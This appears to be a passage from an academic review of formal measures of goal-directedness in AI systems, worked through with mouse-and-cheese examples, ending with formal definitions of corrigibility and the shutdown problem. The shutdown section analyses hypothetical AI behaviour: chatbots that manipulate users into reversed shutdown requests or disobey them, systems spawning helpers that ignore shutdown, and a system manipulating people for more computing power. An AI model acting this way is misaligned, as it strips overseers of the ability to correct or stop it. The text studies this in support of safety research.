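1. **Find the arrows.** Hold all variables except two fixed, vary one of the two, and see whether the other responds. Here the decision rule responds both to the ice and to the location of the cheese.
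2. **Separate ends from means.** Cut a variable off from its effects and check whether the decision rule still responds to that variable's mechanism. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means. U has no further effects to cut, so the response to the cheese's location remains.
3. **Check that the response depends on consequences.** Make the action ineffective and see whether the response disappears. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese.
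4. **Label the variables.** An arrow that passes steps 2 and 3 is *terminal*. It runs from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision.

Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure identifies the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way. Experimenters must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Each agent's decisions must affect its own utilities, and different agents must not share a utility. When a human and a robot do share one, the procedure wrongly treats them as a single agent. Only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming terminal arrows. This last assumption in effect restates the definition, that only agents adapt in this way. The theorem therefore shows that experiments can find agents in this sense, but it gives no independent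 reason to accept the definition.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether it includes the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

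### The dispute over mechanism variables

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the definition does not settle which variables are mechanisms. In their mouse example, S is the side where the cheese lies, and T is whether the mouse gets the cheese. One can treat S as an ordinary variable, but one can also call it the mechanism of T, because it determines which direction leads to the cheese. The mouse's reaction to S then looks like a rule that adapts to a mechanism. The procedure finds an agent in the diagram with mechanism variables and none in the diagram without them, although MacDermott and colleagues consider the two essentially the same causal model. MEG gives both the same score.

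The best defence of Kenton and colleagues is that the labels "mechanism" and "ordinary variable" describe different experiments. They suggest imagining that the mouse returns to the grid many times and can change its rule only between rounds. A change to a mechanism lasts for all rounds, so the mouse can adapt to it, whereas a change to an ordinary variable affects a single round, after the mouse has settled on a rule. On this reading, S is an ordinary variable because it varies from round to round and the mouse sees it before moving. Calling S a mechanism would describe an experiment in which the cheese stays on one side long enough for the mouse to learn where it is.

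The drawings also differ in what they can represent about new situations. Suppose one mouse runs towards the smell of cheese by reflex, while another does so because it has learned that this gets it fed. They behave identically in ordinary rounds, so the drawing without mechanisms is the same for both. Now suppose someone installs a moving floor that carries the mouse right when it sets off left, and vice versa. The reflex mouse keeps running towards the smell and always misses the cheese, while the learner changes its rule. A drawing with mechanisms can represent this difference.

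Even if one relabels S as a mechanism, step 3 needs information that the original model lacks about a situation in which the mouse's movements make no difference. For example, a wire screen could let the smell through but keep the mouse away from the cheese. When the cheese changes sides behind the screen, the reflex mouse still changes direction, so the arrow is not terminal. Without such a situation, the procedure keeps the arrow by default and counts the reflex mouse as an agent, but the correctness theorem no longer applies.

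Kenton and colleagues give a more practical example of one ordinary diagram with two meanings. Recommendation systems may push users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal would reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the ordinary diagram, this leaves the system with no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers often build such a user model from data on how people reacted to past recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The mechanism diagram shows this connection, which the ordinary diagram leaves out.

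The two drawings therefore contain different information if the mechanism variables stand for experiments someone could run. MacDermott and colleagues are still right that the definition is incomplete without a description of those experiments. Someone has to decide how long a round lasts and whether the system includes its designers, and as the thermostat example shows, these choices can reverse the verdict.

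MacDermott and colleagues name as MEG's main drawback that it need not generalise beyond the situations in which someone measured it, and they leave a version that uses interventions to future work. The two mice show that the details would matter:

| Situation | MEG of reflex mouse | MEG of learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reversing floor | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Each floor half the time, scored together | 0 | 0.69 |

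MEG does not distinguish the mice when it scores each floor separately, because it treats reliable failure like reliable success. But across both floors, the reflex mouse does no better than chance, and no single value of the rationality parameter predicts its behaviour better than random guessing. A version of MEG that assumes the same goal and rationality parameter in all situations would therefore agree with Kenton and colleagues about these two mice.

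### Allowing for ability

In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness for language models that is meant to distinguish a lack of ability from the lack of a goal. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the researchers first estimate a model's relevant abilities in controlled environments, then compute the best behaviour possible with those abilities and compare it with what the model does. By this measure, a weak model that does as well as it can is fully goal-directed towards the task, whereas a model that could do much better is making little use of its abilities.

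A mouse with a poor sense of smell illustrates the difference from MEG. Suppose its nose indicates the correct side four times out of five, and it always follows its nose. It finds the cheese 80% of the time, which is the best it can do with its ability. Its MEG is 0.19 if the causal model treats the true location as what the mouse observes. If the observer adds the smell to the model as what the mouse observes instead, following the smell is the only optimal policy, and MEG rises to its maximum of 0.69. In this case the two approaches disagree only if the causal model overstates what the mouse can perceive.

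The ability-relative measure depends on good estimates of ability. If a model does not try hard in the ability tests, researchers will underestimate what it can do, and it will seem more goal-directed than it is. The opposite error can occur if a model has each necessary ability but cannot combine them, because its failure will look like a lack of effort. Researchers also have to know which task to measure, so the method does not reveal goals that nobody has thought of.

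### Beliefs, goals and search inside the system

Biehl and Virgo's test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* applies to a machine that receives inputs and whose outputs depend only on its current internal state. An interpretation includes a model of how an imagined world changes and produces inputs, and it assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over that world's hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to the new state is the old belief updated on that input by Bayes' theorem. The machine counts as an agent under this interpretation if its outputs are also the best ones for some goal given those beliefs.

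For example, a simple device might count the whiffs of cheese from the left, subtract those from the right, and point left if the difference n is positive and right if it is negative. If each whiff comes from the correct side with probability 0.8 and the odds start even, the odds that the cheese is on the left are 4ⁿ to 1. Another whiff from the left raises n by 1 and multiplies these odds by 4, so n can represent a belief about where the cheese is, and the device always points to the more probable side. But if each whiff is correct with probability 0.9, odds of 9ⁿ to 1 fit equally well. The device's workings do not determine which of these beliefs it has.

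The beliefs also do not have to be true. Biehl and Virgo require a system's reasoning and actions to fit its own model of the world, so the device passes even if there is no cheese anywhere. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they disregard how the system came into being and whether it would adapt to a change in its environment. Their test excludes systems that only approximate Bayesian updating, but it may still be too easy to pass. If every action earns the same reward, then every action is optimal, so any machine solves that problem. A useful version has to exclude such trivial goals, just as the behavioural measures have to exclude invented ones.

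A related theorem suggests that some interpretation in terms of beliefs is nearly always available. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove a different version for deterministic systems. If a thermostat can keep a room between 19 and 25 °C indefinitely from some starting conditions, then there is a set of combined states of thermostat and room that all lie within this range and lead only to one another. An observer can interpret each thermostat state as the belief that the room is in one of the states paired with it. These beliefs stay consistent as the system runs.

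Such a belief may contain almost no information. In a cellar whose temperature never leaves the range, a thermostat that does nothing also regulates successfully, and its only belief might be that the temperature is within the range. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that the observer attributes the model to the system. Their theorem therefore does not distinguish systems that represent their surroundings in detail from those that hardly represent them.

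Stricter definitions require a system to have a particular internal structure. A *mesa-optimiser*, for instance, is a trained system that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. A lookup table with the same policy would have the same MEG, but it would not be a mesa-optimiser because it performs no search. Researchers have not agreed on what it means for a neural network to represent an objective explicitly. Richard Ngo lists self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, and counts a system as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of these. Kenton and colleagues comment that this is a much stronger notion of agency than theirs and that each property is open to interpretation.

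Finding a goal inside a network is also difficult in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard object that classifiers trained on internal activations, like Xu and Rivera's, do not determine how specific the goal is. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time, and the evidence may fit all three. MacDermott and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They suggest that if researchers could work out the algorithms a network has learned, they might identify its goals in a way that still holds in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues also plan to compute MEG for utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states, which would combine the two approaches.

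### From competent behaviour to a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently general competence requires information about the environment. In their theorem, a "world model" is a set of approximate probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term has many uses, including for video generators and learned simulators.

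The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. A goal is a sequence of conditions, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and turning on the dishwasher in the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of conditions in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate any transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

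√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose that an attempt to step right on the ice succeeds with probability 0.75, which the observer does not know. The observer gives the agent the goal of making 100 attempts with either at most r successes or more than r, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. An optimal agent will choose "more than r" for every r up to 74 and "at most r" from 75 onwards, so the observer can infer from where it switches that the probability is about 0.75.

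For this probability and a depth of 100, the error is at most 0.06 for an optimal agent and 0.19 for one that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9). At a depth of 10,000, the weaker agent's maximum error falls to 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information about the transition probabilities if it has a reasonable chance of achieving long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step need not contain any such information.

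They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average. The method may therefore work for agents that do not meet the condition, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

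Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof have no time limit and an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts. Only the agent's first decision, which bet to take, requires intelligence. Cifuentes notes that such an agent could achieve a goal without knowing it, that a penalty for taking too long might invalidate the result, and that an agent needs no knowledge of the underlying world if its goals concern only its own observations.

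None of this shows that a system has goals of its own. In the theorem, the observer supplies the goal and recovers the world model. Inferring a goal from behaviour is a different problem, and the usual methods for it assume the world model is already known. The theorem also requires competence at many goals, so it does not apply to a mouse that excels at finding cheese but can do nothing else. Such a mouse can have the maximum MEG without containing a world model in this sense.

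The theorem also gives only limited support to structural definitions. Richens and colleagues showed that the policy encodes a world model, but they say this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A vast table that lists the right action for every goal and history would do no search, yet it would satisfy the theorem too, since an observer could extract the same probabilities from it.

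A variant of the theorem comes closer to Biehl and Virgo's account. If the agent is competent according to its own model of the world, rather than in the real world, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this version has to assume that the agent has a model.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Richens and colleagues summarise, shows that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent can achieve many goals in a fixed environment by knowing only that two things occur together, but an agent that must cope with interventions has to know which one causes the other. Kenton and colleagues' definition is much less demanding, since a system can satisfy it by adapting to a single kind of change. Adaptation therefore implies a causal world model only when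 it is broad and successful.

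## Test cases on which measures of goal-directedness disagree

A mouse is clearly goal-directed if it heads for the cheese wherever the cheese is and finds a new route when the old one stops working. The definitions discussed so far mostly agree on this case, but they disagree about more unusual ones. The table applies five of the definitions to six unusual cases. An asterisk marks a new calculation from the published formulas, and the other verdicts come from the literature. A single mouse makes ten runs with two possible moves, and the candidate goal is to reach the cheese.

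| Case | MEG | Orseau and colleagues (probability of an agent) | Xu and Rivera (G, average 1) | Kosoy (bits) | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that always runs away from the cheese | 0.69, the maximum | 0.77* | 2, as for a mouse that seeks it* | Within a few bits of a mouse that seeks it* | Agent if it would adapt* |
| Arbitrary lookup table, scored on its own actions | The maximum | Over 0.99* | 1 on average* | About 0 | Not an agent* |
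| Stone that cannot move | 0 | 0.5* | 1* | About 0 or less* | Not an agent |
| Mouse with no cheese in reach, moving at random | 0 | 0.73* | 1* | About 0 or less* | Not an agent* |
| Two mice that differ only in their first move | 69 and 0* | 0.96 and 0.80* | 0 and 0* | Equal to within a few bits* | Neither, if their rules never change* |
| Goal that becomes easier to satisfy | Falls | Falls sharply* | Falls, then rises* | Small throughout* | No effect* |

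### Opposite goals

MEG is the same for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese as for one that always reaches it. The method of Orseau and colleagues also happens to give both mice the same score, 0.77. It averages over all error rates, including 100%, and with only two moves to choose from, an agent that always errs always runs away.

The measures disagree if the mouse can also step to either side. Let a step towards the cheese be worth 1, a sideways step 0 and a step away −1. Both mice then have the maximum MEG of 1.39, but the probability that the mouse is an agent is above 0.99 for the one that seeks the cheese and below 0.01 for the one that flees. The fleeing mouse's probability is low because an agent that always errs should spread its errors over all three wrong moves, and this mouse makes only one of them.

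The difference disappears once the observer also considers the opposite goal. If "get away from the cheese" is added to the candidate goals with equal weight, the fleeing mouse's probability rises to 0.99. Other measures include opposites from the start. Xu and Rivera draw rewards uniformly from −1 to 1, so every reward function is as likely as its negative. In Kosoy's measure, replacing a utility function U with 1 − U adds only a few bits of complexity. MacDermott and colleagues define a version of MEG that covers every utility function of a chosen variable. If the variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three candidates: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

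The choice between signed and unsigned MEG therefore matters only when someone asks about a particular goal. An overseer who wants to know whether a system works for its users needs signed MEG, because a system that sabotages its users can be as predictable as one that helps them.

### Invented goals

A lookup table filled in at random has no goal in any ordinary sense, yet like any deterministic policy it gets the maximum MEG for its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. Kosoy's complexity penalty cancels out a goal invented to fit such a table. The average of G over all policies is exactly 1, because the probabilities of drawing each policy add up to 1.

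Orseau and colleagues' method can go badly wrong here. For example, suppose we watch a table with ten situations and two options in each act five times in every situation. If the agent family contains all 1,024 goals that prescribe one option for each situation, with equal weights, the odds in favour of an agent are over 2,000 to 1, even though each goal just specifies a table. The device family is less probable because it has a separate unknown probability for every situation, whereas the agent family has only one error rate. If the devices are instead fixed tables with a single error rate, the two families are identical and the probability of an agent is 0.5.

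Leaving actions out of the utility function, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, fails if another variable copies them. Suppose a program writes each of its outputs to a log file. The file is part of the world, but a utility function defined on its contents can reward exactly what the program does, so every deterministic program again gets the maximum. The observer therefore has to exclude copies too, and in a real system it may be hard to tell what counts as a copy. Kosoy's penalty applies to both actions and copies, but nobody can compute it exactly.

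### Two mice and two doors

A small example supports the warning by MacDermott and colleagues about almost identical policies. Suppose a mouse enters one of two rooms and makes 100 runs there, with the cheese on a random side each time. Its rule is to go to the cheese if it is in the left room and to follow an arbitrary list of moves if it is in the right room. Two mice have these same rules, but the first enters the left room and the second enters the right. If the goal is to get as much cheese as possible, MEG is 69 for the first mouse and 0 for the second.

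G is 0 for both mice because it depends on a policy's moves in every state, and a policy that ignores the cheese in one room is not optimal for any reward that depends on getting cheese. Kosoy's measure also gives the two mice nearly equal scores, but for a different reason. Under her measure, the observer can choose the system's beliefs, and so can suppose that the second mouse expects the right-hand door to lead to the left room, a mistake that takes only a few bits to describe.

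Which verdict is more useful depends on the question. The cheese is irrelevant to predicting what the second mouse will do in the right room, but it matters to anyone who might move the mouse to the left room, where it would go straight for the cheese.

### Easy goals

In CliffWorld, MEG for the actual reward mostly fell as the goal became easier to satisfy. A simpler example shows how other measures respond. A mouse can go north, south, east or west, and it goes north ten times in a row. The northern square always has cheese, and the number of other squares with cheese varies. All the figures are new calculations.

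| Squares with cheese | MEG per run | Probability of an agent | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | Below 0.001 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | Below 0.001 | 1 |

MEG falls gradually, but the probability of an agent drops sharply as soon as there is a second piece of cheese. An agent that is indifferent between two squares would choose the northern one ten times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, whereas "always go north" is a simple reaction rule. G returns to 1 when all four squares have cheese, because every policy is then equally good for every reward.

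If the candidate goals include reaching the northern square, MEG is 1.39 in every row, much as the unknown-utility score stayed high in CliffWorld. But in this example the mouse's move completely determines which square it reaches, so a mouse that always went south would score just as high for reaching the southern square, with or without cheese there.

### Goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard use extreme cases to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so no strategy is better than any other. They say that wandering at random then becomes indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese, and that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In another, a stone "craves" cheese but cannot move. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

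MacDermott and colleagues' theorem gives the opposite result for the missing cheese, since MEG is 0 for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is not a problem for MEG, because a score of 0 means that none of the behaviours is goal-directed towards the cheese at all.

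The theorem also covers the stone, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge. They think it may not cover the black hole, depending on what "affecting" a utility function means, since the mouse's choices do lead to different states. The theorem's condition concerns the arrows in the causal graph, and a graph of this case might well contain a path from the mouse's choice to its utility. But the proof requires only that all policies do equally well, so MEG is 0 with or without the path. MEG can be positive only for a different goal, such as entering the black hole from the left.

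The missing cheese is a better objection to Orseau and colleagues' measure. An agent with an unreachable goal has no reason to prefer any move. If it therefore chooses at random, the hypothesis that a system is such an agent predicts a random walk very well. A mouse that goes left five times and right five times gets a 0.73 probability of being an agent. The same problem could reverse one of their published verdicts. They gave a random path of 100 steps a probability of 0.08, and adding a fifth balloon sealed off behind walls would raise this to about 0.80. These figures assume that an agent with no worse options always takes one of the best. The published formula reserves some probability for worse options even when there are none, which lowers 0.73 to 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.10. Excluding goals that the system cannot affect would solve the problem.

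A falling stone is a harder case for MEG than a stone that cannot move. Suppose the observer treats the stone's direction as a decision between up and down. The stone always goes down, so a utility function that rewards low positions predicts its path perfectly, and MEG takes its maximum value, 0.69 per step. Newton's laws predict the path just as well, but MEG compares the goal's predictions only with chance. Orseau and colleagues compare them with those of a physical description, so they regard the stone as a device. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that a stone's direction is not a decision, but their measure takes the list of possible decisions as given.

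Rajcic and Søgaard are also right that having a goal differs from having a chance to achieve it. For example, a hungry mouse may want cheese even if its box is empty. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score shows a lack of evidence of a goal, not necessarily the lack of a goal, so an experimenter would have to put cheese within reach to test whether the mouse wants it.

### The case against objective measurement

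Rajcic and Søgaard also raise broader objections that do not depend on these cases. They argue that the evidence never determines how specific a goal is, and they raise the same problem for classifiers trained on a network's activations. Experiments can rule out some descriptions of a mouse's goal, for example by replacing the cheese with cream cheese, but one can always add another detail. This is a strong objection to any claim to have found the one true description of a goal, but a weaker objection to the score itself. If two descriptions assign the same utility to every outcome in the model, MEG is the same for both, so the degree of goal-directedness can be definite even when the goal is ambiguous.

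Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual formulas do not apply when interaction between agents creates a loop in the causal graph. In their example, two mice move simultaneously while each observes the other's decision. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The example is less of a problem for MEG than it looks. If the mice move at the same moment, neither can react to the other's current move. If they react to earlier moves, the observer can remove the loop by using a separate variable for each time step. The observer can also compute MEG for one mouse without solving the game, by treating the other mouse's actual rule as part of the environment. The difficulty returns if each mouse keeps revising its rule in response to the other's.

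Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goals, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways and a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might be aware only of looking for something yellow, although what it finds and eats is cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

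This is weak evidence that goals leave no detectable trace, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers may have been unsuited to the task. Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations instead of weights, and it could at least detect how a language model had been trained.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure shows only how well a model fits the system, but they accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They propose simulating many interacting agents and watching how goal-directed behaviour emerges. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI system whatever its goal. It answers the worry that goals are mere interpretation by pointing out that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. On this view, the score is relative but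 not subjective, because two observers who use the same causal model, policy and candidate goals will calculate the same MEG.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that agency is relative to a *reference frame*, the set of choices an observer must make to check whether a system is an agent. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency, on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Their reason for thinking agency is relative is that each of these four conditions depends on such a choice.

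An observer has to draw a boundary to distinguish a system from its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which one can count as part of the person for some activities but not others. The boundary of a learning program may include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal. The need for a boundary proves little by itself, because observers who draw different boundaries may be discussing different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and also base their argument on the other conditions.

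Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the choice of causal variables. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its movement, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure tests for roughly this property, and they state that its result depends on the variables in the model. The dispute over mechanism variables is an example of this dependence.

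The cases above support the premise about goals most strongly. Abel and colleagues note that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Observers therefore need a further principle, such as simplicity, maximum entropy or usefulness for prediction, to pick out the meaningful goals. The choice of principle can greatly change the result, since the random lookup table gets the maximum score without a complexity penalty and about zero with one.

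Finally, whether a fixed policy adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. It adapts in the sense that it responds differently to different situations, but not in the stricter sense of changing how it responds to the same situation. Kenton and colleagues use the stricter sense when they deny that most finished policies are agents.

These premises show that an observer has to make choices. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that these choices are arbitrary, but several frames can be possible without being equally good. They themselves suggest that one might choose the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power, and they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and have not yet formally defined a frame or given a proof.

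Such a theory would need rules for converting scores between different descriptions of a system, just as physics has exact rules for converting speeds between reference frames. Measures of goal-directedness have only fragments of such rules, including MEG's scale invariance and the theorem on pseudo-terminal goals. No known rule converts the score for one choice of system boundary into the score for another.

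### Agreement within a fixed frame

Some disagreements disappear if two researchers agree on the system's boundary, the causal variables, the environment and the candidate goals. For example, if the candidate goals include both reaching the cheese and avoiding it, the fleeing mouse can qualify as goal-directed in some sense under all five definitions, although its score under Kosoy's is small and Kenton and colleagues require it to adapt.

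Other disagreements remain even when researchers agree on every variable. The two mice that enter different rooms have the same boundary, environment and candidate goal, yet MEG is 69 for one and 0 for the other, while G is 0 for both. The definitions differ over whether behaviour in unvisited rooms counts. For the falling stone, researchers can still disagree about whether a goal has to predict its motion better than chance or better than physics does.

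Abel and colleagues' frames include variables, boundaries, a principle for deciding when a system is meaningfully pursuing a goal, and a choice of what counts as adaptation. If the researchers settle all of these, they will agree, but only because they have adopted the same definition. They may still disagree if their shared frame leaves the definition open.

### One concept or a cluster of traits

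Some researchers think we shouldn't expect a single formal definition of goal-directedness, any more than of "table" or "democracy". They see the word as covering a loose cluster of traits, such as planning, flexibility and concern for distant consequences, and think the useful work is to find out which traits matter for a given purpose and how they interact. The test cases fit this view quite well. The mouse that seeks cheese and adapts has several of these traits and causes little dispute, while the disputed systems have some of the traits but lack others.

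A cluster of definitions can still have a core that researchers adapt to different uses. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has worked this way on causation, testing a formal definition against a long series of puzzle cases and then adjusting it to the problem at hand. For goal-directedness, a plausible core is the idea that a goal should predict behaviour better than some rival description, because the measures of MacDermott and colleagues, Orseau and colleagues, and Xu and Rivera all make such a comparison. The idea fits Kosoy's measure less well, and it excludes Kenton and colleagues' definition unless the predictions must also hold after the environment changes.

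Another proposal is to look for a definition of goal-directedness that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and to conclude that the arguments fail if there is none. Critics reply that it would be very hard to show that no definition works, and that the arguments already rely on the ordinary intuitions that a definition is supposed to clarify.

The purpose can still rule out some definitions. Suppose someone argues that an AI system will keep pursuing its goal after its operators change its surroundings. A high MEG in the original surroundings does not support this claim, as the reflex mouse on the reversing floor showed. They would need evidence that the system would change its behaviour to reach the same goal.

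## Corrigibility: what has been proved equivalent and what has not

Researchers have mostly compared definitions of goal-directedness case by case, but they have proved theorems relating definitions of corrigibility. Carey and Everitt expressed several notions of human control in a single causal framework, so a disagreement between two notions cannot come from a difference in the underlying models. Their results include one equivalence, one implication that holds in every model, and a partial converse that needs extra conditions.

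### The shutdown problem

The framework is a causal model called a *shutdown problem*. Its main variables form a chain, D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U, to which a particular model may add other variables and arrows:

- D₁ is the system's first decision, which may influence the human.
- H is the human's request. H = 0 asks the system to shut down, and H = 1 lets it continue.
- D₂ is the system's second decision, which is usually whether to comply.
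- S is 0 if the system and any other systems it has created have shut down, and 1 if anything is still running.
- U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

Keeping D₂ separate from S lets the model represent a system that tries to shut down but cannot, because it has already created helpers that ignore it. The model can also represent a human who shuts the system down directly. It contains only one request, but Carey and Everitt suggest treating a longer interaction as a series of such snapshots.

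In their chatbot example, a variable L records whether the user enjoys the conversation (L = 1) or not (L = 0), each with probability 1/2. If the chatbot does not manipulate the user, the user asks it to stop exactly when they do not enjoy talking to it, so H = L. Manipulation reverses the request, so H = 1 − L. The user's utility is 0 if the chatbot shuts down. If it keeps running, the utility is 1 if the user enjoys the conversation and −1 if not.

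A chatbot that *respects and obeys* does not manipulate the user and does what the user asks. It keeps running only for users who enjoy the conversation, so its expected utility is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. The manipulative chatbot from the first section *manipulates and inverts*. It gets users to reverse their request, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so it keeps running for the same users and also achieves 1/2.

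### Instructability and alignment

Let x stand for everything that influences the human's request. In the example, this is L and whether the chatbot manipulated the user. Let U_{S=0} be the utility the human would get if someone shut the system down from outside after its first decision. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system shuts down on request, even where the actual human would not make one.
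- **Vigilance:** if E[U | x] < E[U_{S=0} | x], then H = 0. The human asks for shutdown whenever the system's actual policy has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down does not leave the human below the neutral level.

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures with probability 1 that the human is vigilant. It is *weakly* shutdown instructable if it meets the same conditions but only has to obey requests the human actually makes, so that P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. If a chatbot's only user always enjoys the conversation and never asks it to stop, the chatbot could be weakly shutdown instructable even if its program ignored all requests, but it would not be shutdown instructable.

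The word "ensures" makes the system partly responsible for what the human asks, so the system may have to warn its overseer about its own plans, for example. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) takes a similar view. It drops an earlier requirement that systems never cause shutdown requests, because it may be good for a system to encourage them when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Carey (2024) divides responsibility more clearly in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, summing up the results as showing that the system cannot harm the overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

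Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define a property that does not depend on requests. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down with probability 1 whenever E[U | x] < E[U_{S=0} | x].

Under this definition, a policy is shutdown aligned exactly when E[U | x] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | x] for every x that can occur. If a system is certain to shut down given x, the two expectations are equal, so an aligned system never meets the "whenever" condition, which requires the first to be smaller. Carey and Everitt use this step in one of their proofs, but they do not mention that, with an aligned system, the human never has a reason to ask for shutdown and so counts as vigilant whatever they ask for.

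The table applies the definitions to five possible chatbots. The last column is for the case where the user's values change and they only want the chatbot to do as they say, so U is 1 if it complies and −1 if it doesn't. Shutting the chatbot down from outside would give an average of 0 in every row of both utility columns.

| Policy | Obedient | User vigilant | Shutdown aligned | Expected utility | If the user only wants to be obeyed |
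|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | No | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | −1 |
| Manipulate and obey | Yes | No | No | −1/2 | 1 |
| Respect and invert | No | Yes | No | −1/2 | −1 |
| Always shut down | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows a weakness in the definition of vigilance. The manipulated user asks for the wrong thing every time, but still counts as vigilant because the chatbot shuts down at the right times anyway. Carey and Everitt explain that the respectful chatbot preserves vigilance by not manipulating the user. But under their formal definition, the manipulative chatbot also preserves vigilance, and it fails to be shutdown instructable only because it is disobedient.

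The definition also permits some manipulation by obedient systems. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the benefit outweighs the harm, a vigilant human has no reason to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt accept this partly because their definition concerns behaviour and its consequences, which are easier to test than a system's intentions.

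### From one definition to the other

Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9) because, if letting the system continue would be worse than shutting it down, a vigilant human will ask it to stop and an obedient system will do so. The proof does not use caution, which serves to guarantee that the system is *beneficial*, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. Obedience and vigilance ensure that the human does at least as well as under shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown is no worse than neutral. A system that is shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial for the same reason.

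For the simpler form of alignment, obedience and vigilance together imply alignment, and alignment implies vigilance. A policy is therefore shutdown instructable if and only if it is obedient, shutdown aligned and cautious. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot in the table lacks only obedience.

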